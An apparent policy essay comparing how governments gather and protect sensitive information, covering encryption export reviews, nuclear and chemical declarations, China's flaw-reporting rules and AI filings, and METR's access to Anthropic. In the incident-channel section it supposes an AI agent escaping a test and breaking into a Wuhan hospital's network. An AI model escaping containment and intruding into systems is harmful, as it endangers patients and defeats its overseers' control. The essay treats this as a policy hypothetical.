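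Export filings would also miss much of what governments want to know about AI. An encryption company that sells only to Americans has nothing to file. Similarly, an AI developer can train a model, and probably serve foreign customers from American data centres, without exporting it. This is why BIS turned to the Defense Production Act for its AI reports.

### A reviewer that also breaks codes

The NSA has a conflict of interest as a reviewer because it both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. A company's description of its product could help it do either. In the Bernstein case, a State Department official justified the export controls on the grounds that encryption could deny the United States access to information from foreign intelligence targets. The government therefore wanted, at least partly, for foreign buyers to have weaker products.

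Many observers outside government reasoned that the NSA must be able to break any product it allowed to be exported. The National Research Council objected that this argument, taken to its logical conclusion, would rule out any agreement between the government and companies on acceptable encryption. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the suspicion was wrong. The government allowed exports of 40-bit products that a student could break, so the NSA presumably could break them too.

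Nearly all the industry representatives who gave evidence to the council complained that the process was unpredictable. Officials did not always give reasons for refusing a licence, and sometimes could not, because the reasons were classified. Companies could not appeal to an independent body. The council observed that a system based on officials' judgement needs considerable trust, and that companies without it are likely to see decisions as arbitrary. Some companies avoided encryption features altogether. The council also thought some foreign customers might avoid American suppliers because an export review could compromise sensitive information.

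The NSA answered that it was willing to discuss a product with the company from the early stages of design, which would make approval easier, and to sign nondisclosure agreements to protect the company's intellectual property. It also said decisions usually took only a few weeks after a formal application, but companies also counted the time spent in discussions before they applied. Early talks did not guarantee a licence, since the NSA would not approve a product that did not yet exist. That was reasonable, because a product's real strength depends on how the company builds it.

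The nondisclosure agreements could stop the NSA from passing a design to a competitor, but they did not resolve the main conflict because they did not bar the agency from exploiting flaws it found. Early consultation could even deepen suspicion, because it gave the agency a chance to influence the design.

The suspicion became harder to dismiss in 2013, when documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption products and influence their design. Companies therefore had reason to ask how else a reviewer might use their designs, although the leak does not show that the agency used export filings in that programme.

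The best argument for the NSA's role is its expertise. Few people outside the agency can judge whether an unfamiliar encryption method is strong, and a Commerce Department licensing officer would probably miss things that an NSA mathematician would notice. The agency can also buy most products and study them, so the filings add less to its power than they might seem to. That argument would not apply to reports on unreleased AI models, which the NSA cannot buy.

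Since 2000, fixed questions and the 30-day deadline have reduced how much companies need to trust the reviewers. But these rules mainly limit the government's power to delay or block an export. Section 1761(h) does not stop the NSA from using what it learns from the reviews for its own intelligence work.

This gap matters more for AI developers because the NSA also decides which models the June 2026 testing order covers. The order's unpublished framework could usefully bar the agency from exploiting weaknesses that developers report in confidence. Developers could rarely detect a violation, so someone outside the NSA, such as an inspector general from another department, would need access to the agency's records to check.

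## Nuclear and chemical declarations

The encryption rules apply to products that companies want to sell abroad, but nuclear and chemical companies face stricter rules. US law makes some nuclear information secret even in a company's own files, including discoveries it made without government help. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, by contrast, require governments to send information about private plants to international bodies whose members include rival states.

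### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in this category until the government declassifies or removes it, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*.

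Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whether a government laboratory or a student produces it, so lawyers call it "born secret" (Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*). Classification under the executive order, by contrast, requires an official's decision, government ownership and a finding of likely damage. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

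The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe the data will be used to injure it. The act does not punish people merely for having an idea that counts as Restricted Data. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the act.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government used that power against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, over an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb, which few people outside the weapons programme understood. The government accepted that much of the underlying science was public, but made the aggregation argument that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another"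 (quoted in Zhang and Henderson).

Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, a newspaper law column published during the case, pointed out that the government had to prove only that the article fit the definition of Restricted Data and that the magazine had the state of mind the act requires. It did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Warren temporarily blocked publication of a magazine article on March 9 and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. On June 12 he heard the magazine's request to lift the injunction in a closed hearing, and he denied it three days later.

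The information stayed secret only until September, when other newspapers published it and the government dropped its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal of the appeal on October 1. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. No appeals court ruled on whether the government may treat a private person's ideas as born secret.

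The case partly supports the aggregation argument, because Morland's article revealed a link that its separate sources did not. The article would therefore have met the test in section 1.7(e) of the classification order. But an injunction against one magazine could not stop others from making the same link, and it showed them that the link was worth looking for. Quist's objection to classifying compilations applies here because anyone could collect the parts.

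### Whether AI know-how should be born secret

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explained how to build a nuclear weapon might be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the answer from public sources. If anyone could extract the information from a model's published weights, the weights might be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they are created. With a closed model, whose developer can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be classified. Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers where the threshold lies and how to test for it, since smaller companies cannot rely on private conversations with officials.

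Treating AI know-how itself as born secret would go much further. Several people have made arguments that point in this direction:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that American laboratories are practically handing their key secrets to China. He recalls that in 1939 Leo Szilard and Edward Teller urged fellow physicists to continue their fission research but keep the results from the Nazis.
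- A congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop advanced AI in 2024, as Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes.
- CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the strongest models to digital nuclear weapons in June 2026, and linked strict control to the risk that rivals would steal them (Antipov 2026, *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе*).

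None of them drafted a "born secret" law, which would make a training method secret from the moment of its discovery. The argument for one is that classifying the government's copy of a method doesn't protect the original on the company's network. A born-secret law would cover both copies, as well as what an engineer remembers after changing jobs.

The main difficulty is defining what the rule covers. Few people outside the nuclear industry need to know how to shape a plutonium core, but the method that trains a frontier model may also train one that reads X-rays. An analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, summarised in Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza*, similarly notes that nuclear technology has fairly well-defined uses and developed under government control, while private companies develop AI for almost every sector. If the law covered "all information concerning the training of advanced models",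 a student who found a way to train a small model with 10% less computing power might hold a state secret. Before discussing it with a foreign classmate, the student would have to work out whether the method also helped larger models.

Researchers would also need clearances to read one another's work, which many of them could not get. The appeals judges' reasoning in the Bernstein encryption case suggests that a ban on publishing would also face a serious constitutional challenge. Zhang and Henderson end by doubting that restricting information is the right tool, even for nuclear secrets, if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct them. They suggest concentrating instead on later steps, such as getting the plutonium or uranium for a bomb.

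A more selective approach seems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for protecting the techniques that materially improve AI systems. It leaves each organisation to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of guarding it. This avoids a sweeping definition but relies on companies to protect secrets whose loss would mostly hurt other people, so the government may need a say over the few most dangerous insights.

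### What governments tell the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections. Their agreements with the IAEA follow a model text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153.

A government gives the agency two main kinds of information. Design information describes each plant's purpose, capacity and location, and the layout of equipment that handles nuclear material. Accounting reports list how much material the plant holds and every change in that amount. Inspectors then compare the books with what they measure:

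*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 410 kg left. If inspectors measure 409.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for, which may be a measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb once the amount of plutonium reaches roughly 8 kg.

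Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires the International Atomic Energy Agency to take every precaution to protect industrial secrets. The agency may share what it learns only with its governing board and with staff who need the information for their work, and only as far as necessary. It may also publish summaries if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

Paragraph 8 allows the agency to request only the minimum information it needs. If a government considers some design information particularly sensitive, it can ask inspectors to examine the material on its own premises instead of sending a copy to Vienna, but it must keep the material available for them to examine again. Keeping this information out of the agency's archive prevents its theft from there, but also makes it harder for the agency's analysts to compare two plants or recheck a detail years later. A similar arrangement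 for AI evidence would involve the same trade-off.

Many countries have also signed an Additional Protocol, which covers more activities, including research and the manufacture of nuclear equipment. It lets governments restrict what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets or information that could help someone build a weapon.

The agency's highest marking is "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive". Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009) that agency officials said releasing such material could gravely damage the agency's interests. A release could expose business secrets, create security problems or reveal discrepancies between countries' reports.

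### What chemical companies declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, depends much more on private companies. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas. The convention sorts such chemicals into three schedules by danger and commercial use, and sets amounts above which a plant must report.

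In the United States, companies send their declarations to BIS, and the government passes the required information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A company that makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must file a declaration because it exceeds the one-tonne threshold. It must identify the site and report its production capacity, how much it made, what the chemical was for and how much it expects to make the next year. International inspectors may also visit the site because the company exceeds a second threshold of ten tonnes.

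The convention's Confidentiality Annex governs how the OPCW handles the information. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum it needs and must store confidential material securely. Where possible, it must keep records in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Photographs and plans that inspectors need for only one site can stay locked up there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

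However, the annex also entitles other member states to receive the declarations, so they can judge whether everyone is complying. China, Russia and Iran are all members. Each must protect what it receives, but an American company cannot check whether it does. Governments can accept this partly because a declaration gives tonnages and purposes but not the production method. For the less dangerous chemicals in Schedule 3, the convention requires only a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

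Ranges could also protect AI developers. In the earlier example, exact reports showed that a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 29 days. If the company reported only a range of 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations, the run could take from 29 to 87 days. A thief waiting for the finished weights would have a window of about two months instead of a precise date. Officials would still know that the run was above the threshold.

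The convention also has rules for "managed access", which limit what inspectors see without simply shutting them out. They are most detailed for challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another. Among other things, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays;
- log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the products they break down into, are present;
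- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. The limit on samples is especially useful because a full analysis might reveal a company's secret process when inspectors need only a yes-or-no answer.

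US law adds its own safeguards. Inspectors may not send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad, and the President can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If an international inspector's actions amount to taking a company's property, including its trade secrets, the company can seek compensation from the United States, so the government bears some of the cost of a leak by a body it does not control. AI companies have no comparable right under any of the US rules on developer information.

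Good rules for protecting declarations do not prevent espionage. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Their hired car contained equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. At the time, the OPCW was analysing the nerve agent used in England against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. As a member, Russia already had a legal right to many of the OPCW's reports.

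### The nuclear list that the US government published

The United States has nuclear weapons, so it has no treaty duty to accept IAEA inspections, but it chose to adopt an Additional Protocol. Its first declaration under that agreement became public by accident in May 2009, before the agency had received it.

The 266-page draft described hundreds of civilian nuclear sites and activities, including work at the Los Alamos and Oak Ridge laboratories. It had 14 diagrams of buildings or facilities. One showed part of a building at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee where the government stores highly enriched uranium, and the text gave the building and vault numbers.

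According to GAO, the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Commerce Department had handled their contributions with some care. The NRC hand-delivered its part to Commerce on a disc. The agencies treated the material as "Official Use Only", but when Commerce combined it, the IAEA's software stamped the pages with an IAEA marking, which has no legal force in the United States. The State Department then described the contents as "Sensitive but Unclassified", a label that meant little to House of Representatives staff. At the time, federal agencies had more than 107 markings for unclassified but sensitive information.

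A House clerk was worried enough to lock the document in a safe while she asked four offices whether she could have it printed. One of them, the IAEA's New York office, correctly told her that each country decides how to treat its own declaration. She concluded that the document could be printed because it was unclassified. The Government Printing Office put it online on May 7. The Federation of American Scientists found it on June 1, and the printing office took it down the next day after reporters asked about it. Copies were still on other websites in October.

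People disagreed about how much harm the release did. Republican Senator Christopher Bond called the document "a virtual treasure map", according to The Washington Times (2009). David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told the newspaper that it was "probably more embarrassing than dangerous". Energy, Commerce and NRC officials said the release did not appear to have damaged national security, because most of the information was already public. The Energy Department asked its laboratories to review their security but did not increase it at any site. The Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida was the only NRC site to express concern, and it decided its existing measures were sufficient.

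But officials from all the agencies that compiled the list also said it was sensitive because it gathered the information in one place. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists was surprised that GAO endorsed this view after finding no adverse consequences.

Aftergood's criticism is largely right. Officials worried about what people with bad intentions might do with the list, but GAO's account gives no example of a specific dangerous fact that a reader could infer only from the whole list. The officials' clearest examples of sensitive content were single facts, such as the vault number at Y-12 or a plant's actual annual production, which would have been just as sensitive on their own. Under section 1.7(e), a general fear that a list might be useful to someone would not justify classifying it.

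The evidence that the release was harmless is also weaker than it appears. No agency formally assessed the damage. Officials said this was unnecessary because they had checked the contents before sending them to Congress. But the laboratories' site managers had assessed only the effect of giving the information to the IAEA, which keeps it confidential, and had not considered the effect of putting it on the internet. A foreign intelligence service would also have kept any use of the list secret.

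The outcome was probably due mainly to what had been left out of the declaration, since this protection still worked after every marking had failed. Congress had barred classified information, Restricted Data and anything of direct national security significance, and several agencies had checked that the declaration complied. An AI regulator could apply the same test before adding a developer's report to a shared file, by asking what would happen if the whole file appeared online.

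### What domestic security rules suggest for AI

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, looks at how seven American industries enforce security standards. The nuclear and chemical cases concern domestic rules against theft and sabotage, which are separate from the treaties. In both industries, a security failure could hurt many people outside the company, so the company has too little reason to pay for enough protection. According to the study, the same problem exists in AI.

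Its comparison of prescriptive and outcome-based rules bears on how much a regulator learns about each company. Prescriptive rules tell companies which measures to take, and an inspector can often record compliance by ticking a box. Outcome-based rules set a goal and let each company decide how to reach it. The chemical programme had 18 outcome-based standards, which suited sites as different as a factory and a university laboratory. But each site had to explain its choices in a detailed plan, and those plans were among the filings in the system that an intruder entered in 2024. Outcome-based rules for AI developers would similarly give the regulator more revealing information than prescriptive ones.

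The study also shows why regulators cannot rely on companies' assurances alone. The Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit found that the contractors it sampled did not consistently apply the required controls. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Audits of health companies also found widespread failures.

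One of the study's proposals, a mandatory system called SAFE-AI, would give a Commerce Department institute strong powers. Developers would register their training runs through a secure portal. Those using more than 10^26 operations would submit security plans designed to resist attacks by foreign states, report serious incidents within 72 hours and file quarterly summaries of lesser ones. They would also undergo regular audits and government break-in tests. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million, and the institute could halt training.

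This would probably improve security at the companies, but the institute would then hold each company's plan and the government's findings about where it failed, which is the kind of archive a foreign intelligence service would most like to read. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which existing system produces the best security, so it is hard to weigh that benefit against the added risk.

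Nuclear law offers a useful way to protect such a file. Since 1980, it has had a special category, "Safeguards Information", for details of how nuclear plants and materials are protected, including security plans and the locations of certain alarms. This information is not classified, but readers generally need a background check and a reason to see it. The rules apply to the plant's own copy as well as the government's. A similar category for AI security plans and unpatched weaknesses would fill much of the gap between business confidentiality and classification. It would be far narrower than a born-secret rule for AI, because it would cover how companies guard their models and not the science. The marking alone would not be enough, since the intruder got into the chemical programme's system even though that programme had its own protected category.

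### Counting material and copying knowledge

The accounting equation can reveal a theft of plutonium because the theft reduces the stock. If a thief copies a company's model weights, the company still has them, and an inspector who checks the stock finds nothing missing. Training methods are even harder to account for, since an engineer can memorize one and take it elsewhere.

Chips and data centres are a better match for nuclear material, because inspectors can visit a site and count the machines, and a large cluster is hard to move or hide. But the significance of a given count changes over time, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. If better training methods cut the computing power needed for a certain ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train could be matched two years later by one that took about 1.1 ×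 10^25, which a threshold set at 10^26 would miss.

The comparison therefore depends on which facts a government wants.

| Information about AI | Nearest nuclear or chemical equivalent | How an inspector could check it | Value of the written record to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Stock and location of nuclear material | Visit and count | Moderate: shows where to look |
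| Size of a training run | Tonnes of a chemical produced | Compare logs with the cluster's capacity | Moderate, and lower if reported as a range |
| Protection of model weights | A plant's security plan | Visit, interview staff and test the defences | High until the company fixes any weaknesses |
| Training method | Weapon design or chemical recipe | Read it or watch it in use | High: the record may contain the whole secret |

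For the first two rows, declarations and visits could work much as they do for nuclear and chemical plants. They are least suitable for training methods. An inspector can report that a plant's plutonium is all there without helping anyone make plutonium, but a report that a company had halved its training costs by changing a particular step would give a rival most of what it needed. Even learning only that a method works can help rivals, because they then know which line of research to pursue.

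This problem is acute when AI models are tested for nuclear risks. In August 2026 Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah introduced the ATOMIC Act, under which researchers at national laboratories would test the largest models for such risks (Deseret News, 2026). The laboratories are a sensible choice because they have staff who are allowed to know the right answers. Suppose a model gives five designs for a weapon component and only the third would work. A reader without expert knowledge could not tell which to trust, but a test report that marked the third as correct would show them. The laboratory could keep the marked answers to itself and tell the developer only which subject its filters should block.

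## China's compulsory reporting of software flaws and AI models

China requires companies to report unfixed software flaws, which hackers can use at once. Nuclear and chemical companies, by contrast, mostly declare stocks and production, which a foreign reader cannot easily turn into a weapon. China also requires AI developers to file details of their public services.

### The 2021 rules on software flaws

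Three Chinese bodies issued the rules in July 2021: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the police ministry, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. Since September 1, 2021, a company that makes software or network equipment has had to report any flaw in its products to an MIIT platform within two days of learning of it. Each company report identifies the product and version, explains how the flaw works and describes the harm it could do. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the two-day duty as still in force and as covering network operators too.

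Independent researchers have no express duty to report flaws, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. But they may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and MIIT, and they may not release code that shows how to exploit it. They also may not tell anyone abroad except the manufacturer, as Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) notes. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed therefore has to tell the manufacturer, which has to tell MIIT. A manufacturer that fails to report or fix a flaw risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), according to the law firm Garrigues.

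MIIT showed in December 2021 that it also expected companies to report flaws in software they had not made. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs, and had reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

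Chinese officials present the rules as defensive. Their stated purpose is to get flaws patched and announced in good time and to help users protect themselves, according to Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. The limits on publishing serve this purpose, since announcing a flaw early tells criminals about it while users are still exposed. The rules also forbid anyone to exploit flaws for "activities that endanger network security", as quoted in The Hacker News' *China Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2021). Cary and Del Rosso accept that the system probably helps Chinese security companies detect attacks if those companies can read the reports, which the study could not confirm.

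### How reports reach the security services

MIIT must share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national centre for responding to cyber incidents. CNCERT/CC runs its own database of flaws and passes material from it to partner organisations, which are supposed to use it to protect their customers. Cary and Del Rosso found that the partners include:

- the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service;
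- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the theft of data from the American insurer Anthem;
- a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that works on both attack and defence.

The Ministry of State Security also runs a separate database that companies join as suppliers. A top-tier member must employ at least 20 researchers who look for flaws and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The scheme grew from 15 companies in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership requirements that the ministry receives at least 1,955 flaws a year this way. Companies join voluntarily, so the 2021 rules do not account for this supply.

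Compulsory reports are more useful to a hacker the longer flaws stay unpatched. Suppose companies report 2,000 flaws a year, each two days after discovery, and release a patch nine days after discovery. Each flaw then stays unpatched for seven days after the report, and the database holds about 38 unpatched flaws on an average day (2,000 × 7 ÷ 365). If patches came 60 days after discovery, it would hold about 318. AI tools that found ten times as many flaws would multiply either figure by ten, unless they also sped up repairs. Many users install patches late, so some flaws would remain useful for longer.

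### Evidence that the reports feed hacking

*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by the US congressional commission USCC, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The strongest public evidence for this concerns the ministry's own database. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found signs that the ministry had held back critical flaws while its hackers used them.

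The evidence on the 2021 rules is more circumstantial. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days (flaws with no patch available) and called the rules a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso point out that Microsoft had less than a year of data. The increase could also have come from better detection or more people looking for flaws. In an interview with Lawfare, Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council said China probably had more people in offensive hacking and that headcount mattered because the search for flaws was still largely manual.

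Cary and Del Rosso also found that CNCERT/CC's database, which had listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, listed only ten in 2022. If MIIT had been passing reports to the manufacturers, the database should have listed the flaws once patches came out. One foreign manufacturer said it submitted its own flaws but received no reports from others in return, and was hearing of fewer flaws from China. However, American policy had already reduced reporting from China before the Chinese rules existed. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) found that some Chinese companies reported fewer flaws after the United States put them on a trade blacklist.

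Newer evidence comes from leaked chats at i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. Employees discussed asking the police ministry for zero-days that researchers found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Bernsen concluded that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The chats show that i-Soon employees wanted these flaws and thought the police had them, but the flaws came from a contest rather than compulsory reports.

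No attack appears to have been publicly traced to a report filed under the 2021 rules. Foreign companies still have good reason to assume that some attacks draw on these reports, because intelligence bodies have access to them and nobody outside the government can check how they are used. In August 2025 Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to security partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. It had been investigating whether a leak from its partner programme had helped Chinese hackers attack its SharePoint software.

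American agencies also find, buy and keep flaws. According to Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, a 2025 Atlantic Council report suggests that the United States should strengthen its own supply of flaws to compete. China differs by compelling companies to report flaws before attackers know of them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to report, but it covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so a leaked report would tell those attackers less.

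Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States not to copy the Chinese system. A shared American database of flaws and intrusions would attract foreign intelligence services, which could use it to learn which of their operations defenders had noticed.

### What AI developers file

China's AI filings go to the Cyberspace Administration and mainly concern what a service shows the public. Since March 2022, companies have had to file recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, within ten working days of launching the service. They submit the algorithm's type, its use and a risk assessment. The regulator publishes the names of the algorithm, company and product, with a short description of how the algorithm works and what it is for, but does not publish the risk assessment.

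In August 2023 China added rules for generative AI services. A developer applies to its provincial office, which passes the file to the national regulator. In practice, the service cannot open to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. The file includes a safety assessment, the sources of the training data, the instructions given to data labelers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 questions. In the assessment, the model must answer at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. Many questions concern political content, such as calls to overthrow the state, while others cover discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing.

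By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. Its public list gives little more than each model's name, company, region and filing date.

The rules' stated approach is to give equal weight to development and security. Unlike BIS's 2024 proposal, they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so research and internal use require no filing. A spy with access to the Chinese filings could learn where developers get their data and how they filter answers, but little about the strongest unreleased models. Inspectors can ask for more, including the scale of the training data and how the algorithm works. They must keep trade secrets confidential, but the rules set no detailed standard for storing them.

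### Controls on AI leaving China

On August 28, 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China updated its list of technologies that require permission to export. The additions included technology for recommending content based on users' data, which is central to TikTok, and some speech technology. The Chinese government said the update would promote technical cooperation and protect national economic security.

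Chinese exporters of restricted technology need preliminary approval before starting serious negotiations, and a licence after signing a contract. Officials can therefore learn of a planned deal while the parties can still change it. They also gain the kind of leverage that the US Commerce Department had over Anthropic in June 2026.

China has since used its powers over a company that had already moved abroad. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI agent developer that had started in China and relocated to Singapore. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with its rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In April the state planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

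The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. The advice was not a formal ban, but the concern about disclosure also underlies American rules on deemed exports.

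Both governments thus treat some AI know-how as a national asset that its owners may not freely sell, though neither does so consistently. China, for example, has let Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download.

### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

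An earlier attempt at talks, in Switzerland in 2024, had gone badly. American officials raised the danger of runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated it as academic and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". The release of Mythos alarmed both governments and revived the idea of a channel between them.

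Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that without notifications there will be no record of cases from which to learn how AI risks develop. In an article carried by 华尔街见闻 as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it calls on China and the US to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share and what happens if one side stays silent.

These points still seem unsettled. In mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent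 says*). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave November 27 as the date of the next dialogue session, but neither government appears to have published the session's results.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an alert might follow if an autonomous agent broke into systems in the other country. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. China is further along. Since November 2025, it has given most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident. California usually gives AI developers 15 days, so the Chinese government might learn of an intrusion before the US government does.

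Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a hospital in Wuhan. The United States could safely tell China when the intrusion began, which internet addresses the agent used, whether the company had stopped the agent and whom to call. The hospital would need these facts at once, and they would not help anyone copy the model. The alert could leave out the design of the test, the model's other abilities and the company's defences.

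The software flaw that let the agent in would be harder to handle. The hospital would need to fix it, but American hospitals might use the same program, and a description of the flaw sent to Beijing could reach the Ministry of State Security. The United States could tell the software's manufacturer first and meanwhile give China a way to block the attack, such as switching off one feature. China would have the same concern about alerting Washington.

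An alert would also have to be believable, because a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either country would assure the other that an AI intrusion was not a deliberate attack. An alert that arrived before the victim noticed the intrusion would be more convincing than one sent after a complaint, which is a reason to send it quickly even if it contains little information.

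Bessent also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could be safe if it covered only procedure. For example, testers could compare how many attempts they give a model at each task without revealing the tasks or how they draw out dangerous abilities.

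## Letting outsiders inspect evidence without taking a copy

Outsiders can sometimes examine sensitive evidence at the company that owns it and publish only their conclusions. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's research. If each model helps build a stronger one, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

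### What METR saw, and on what terms

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. A commentary by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the data, which included:

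- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- figures on how efficiently Anthropic had trained its models over time, and with how much computing power;
- forecasts for a future model;
- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed to the company's progress;
- surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them.

A foreign intelligence service would value almost all of this. For example, it could use the record of who had contributed what to identify people to recruit.

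*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic refused a few requests for data and kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on that point.

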